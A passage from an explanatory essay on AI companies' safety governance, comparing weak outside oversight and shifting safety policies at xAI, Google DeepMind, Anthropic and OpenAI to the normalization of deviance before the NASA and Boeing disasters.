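- **Weak outside oversight:** developers write, run and enforce their own tests. Boeing's employees similarly did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator before two of the aircraft crashed.

Barkett and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual rather than empirical. They chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, so the cases can't show how many organisations with the same weaknesses avoided disaster. They also acknowledge that AI companies are more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing were. Departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies fit their theory, but they would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions.

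One proposed test can partly distinguish learning from the normalization of deviance by when and how companies revise their policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become clearer or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, and the language should become more permissive.

The revisions so far point in different directions. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cybersecurity in July 2025, and that the final version, published that August, omitted them. This looks a lot like NASA's treatment of the eroded seals. Google DeepMind moved the other way a month later, when it narrowed the clause that let it take rivals' safeguards into account. Anthropic cited both its competitors and the inconclusive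 results of its biology tests when it dropped its commitment to pause, so the proposed test can't classify that change.

OpenAI's next revision should be more informative. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the breach and the findings about Astra. New safety information clearly prompted the rewrite, as the learning explanation predicts, but the new version could still make it easier to release a Critical model. The test will also work poorly whenever a rival releases a much stronger model, because the release is both a competitive event and new information about how dangerous these systems are becoming.
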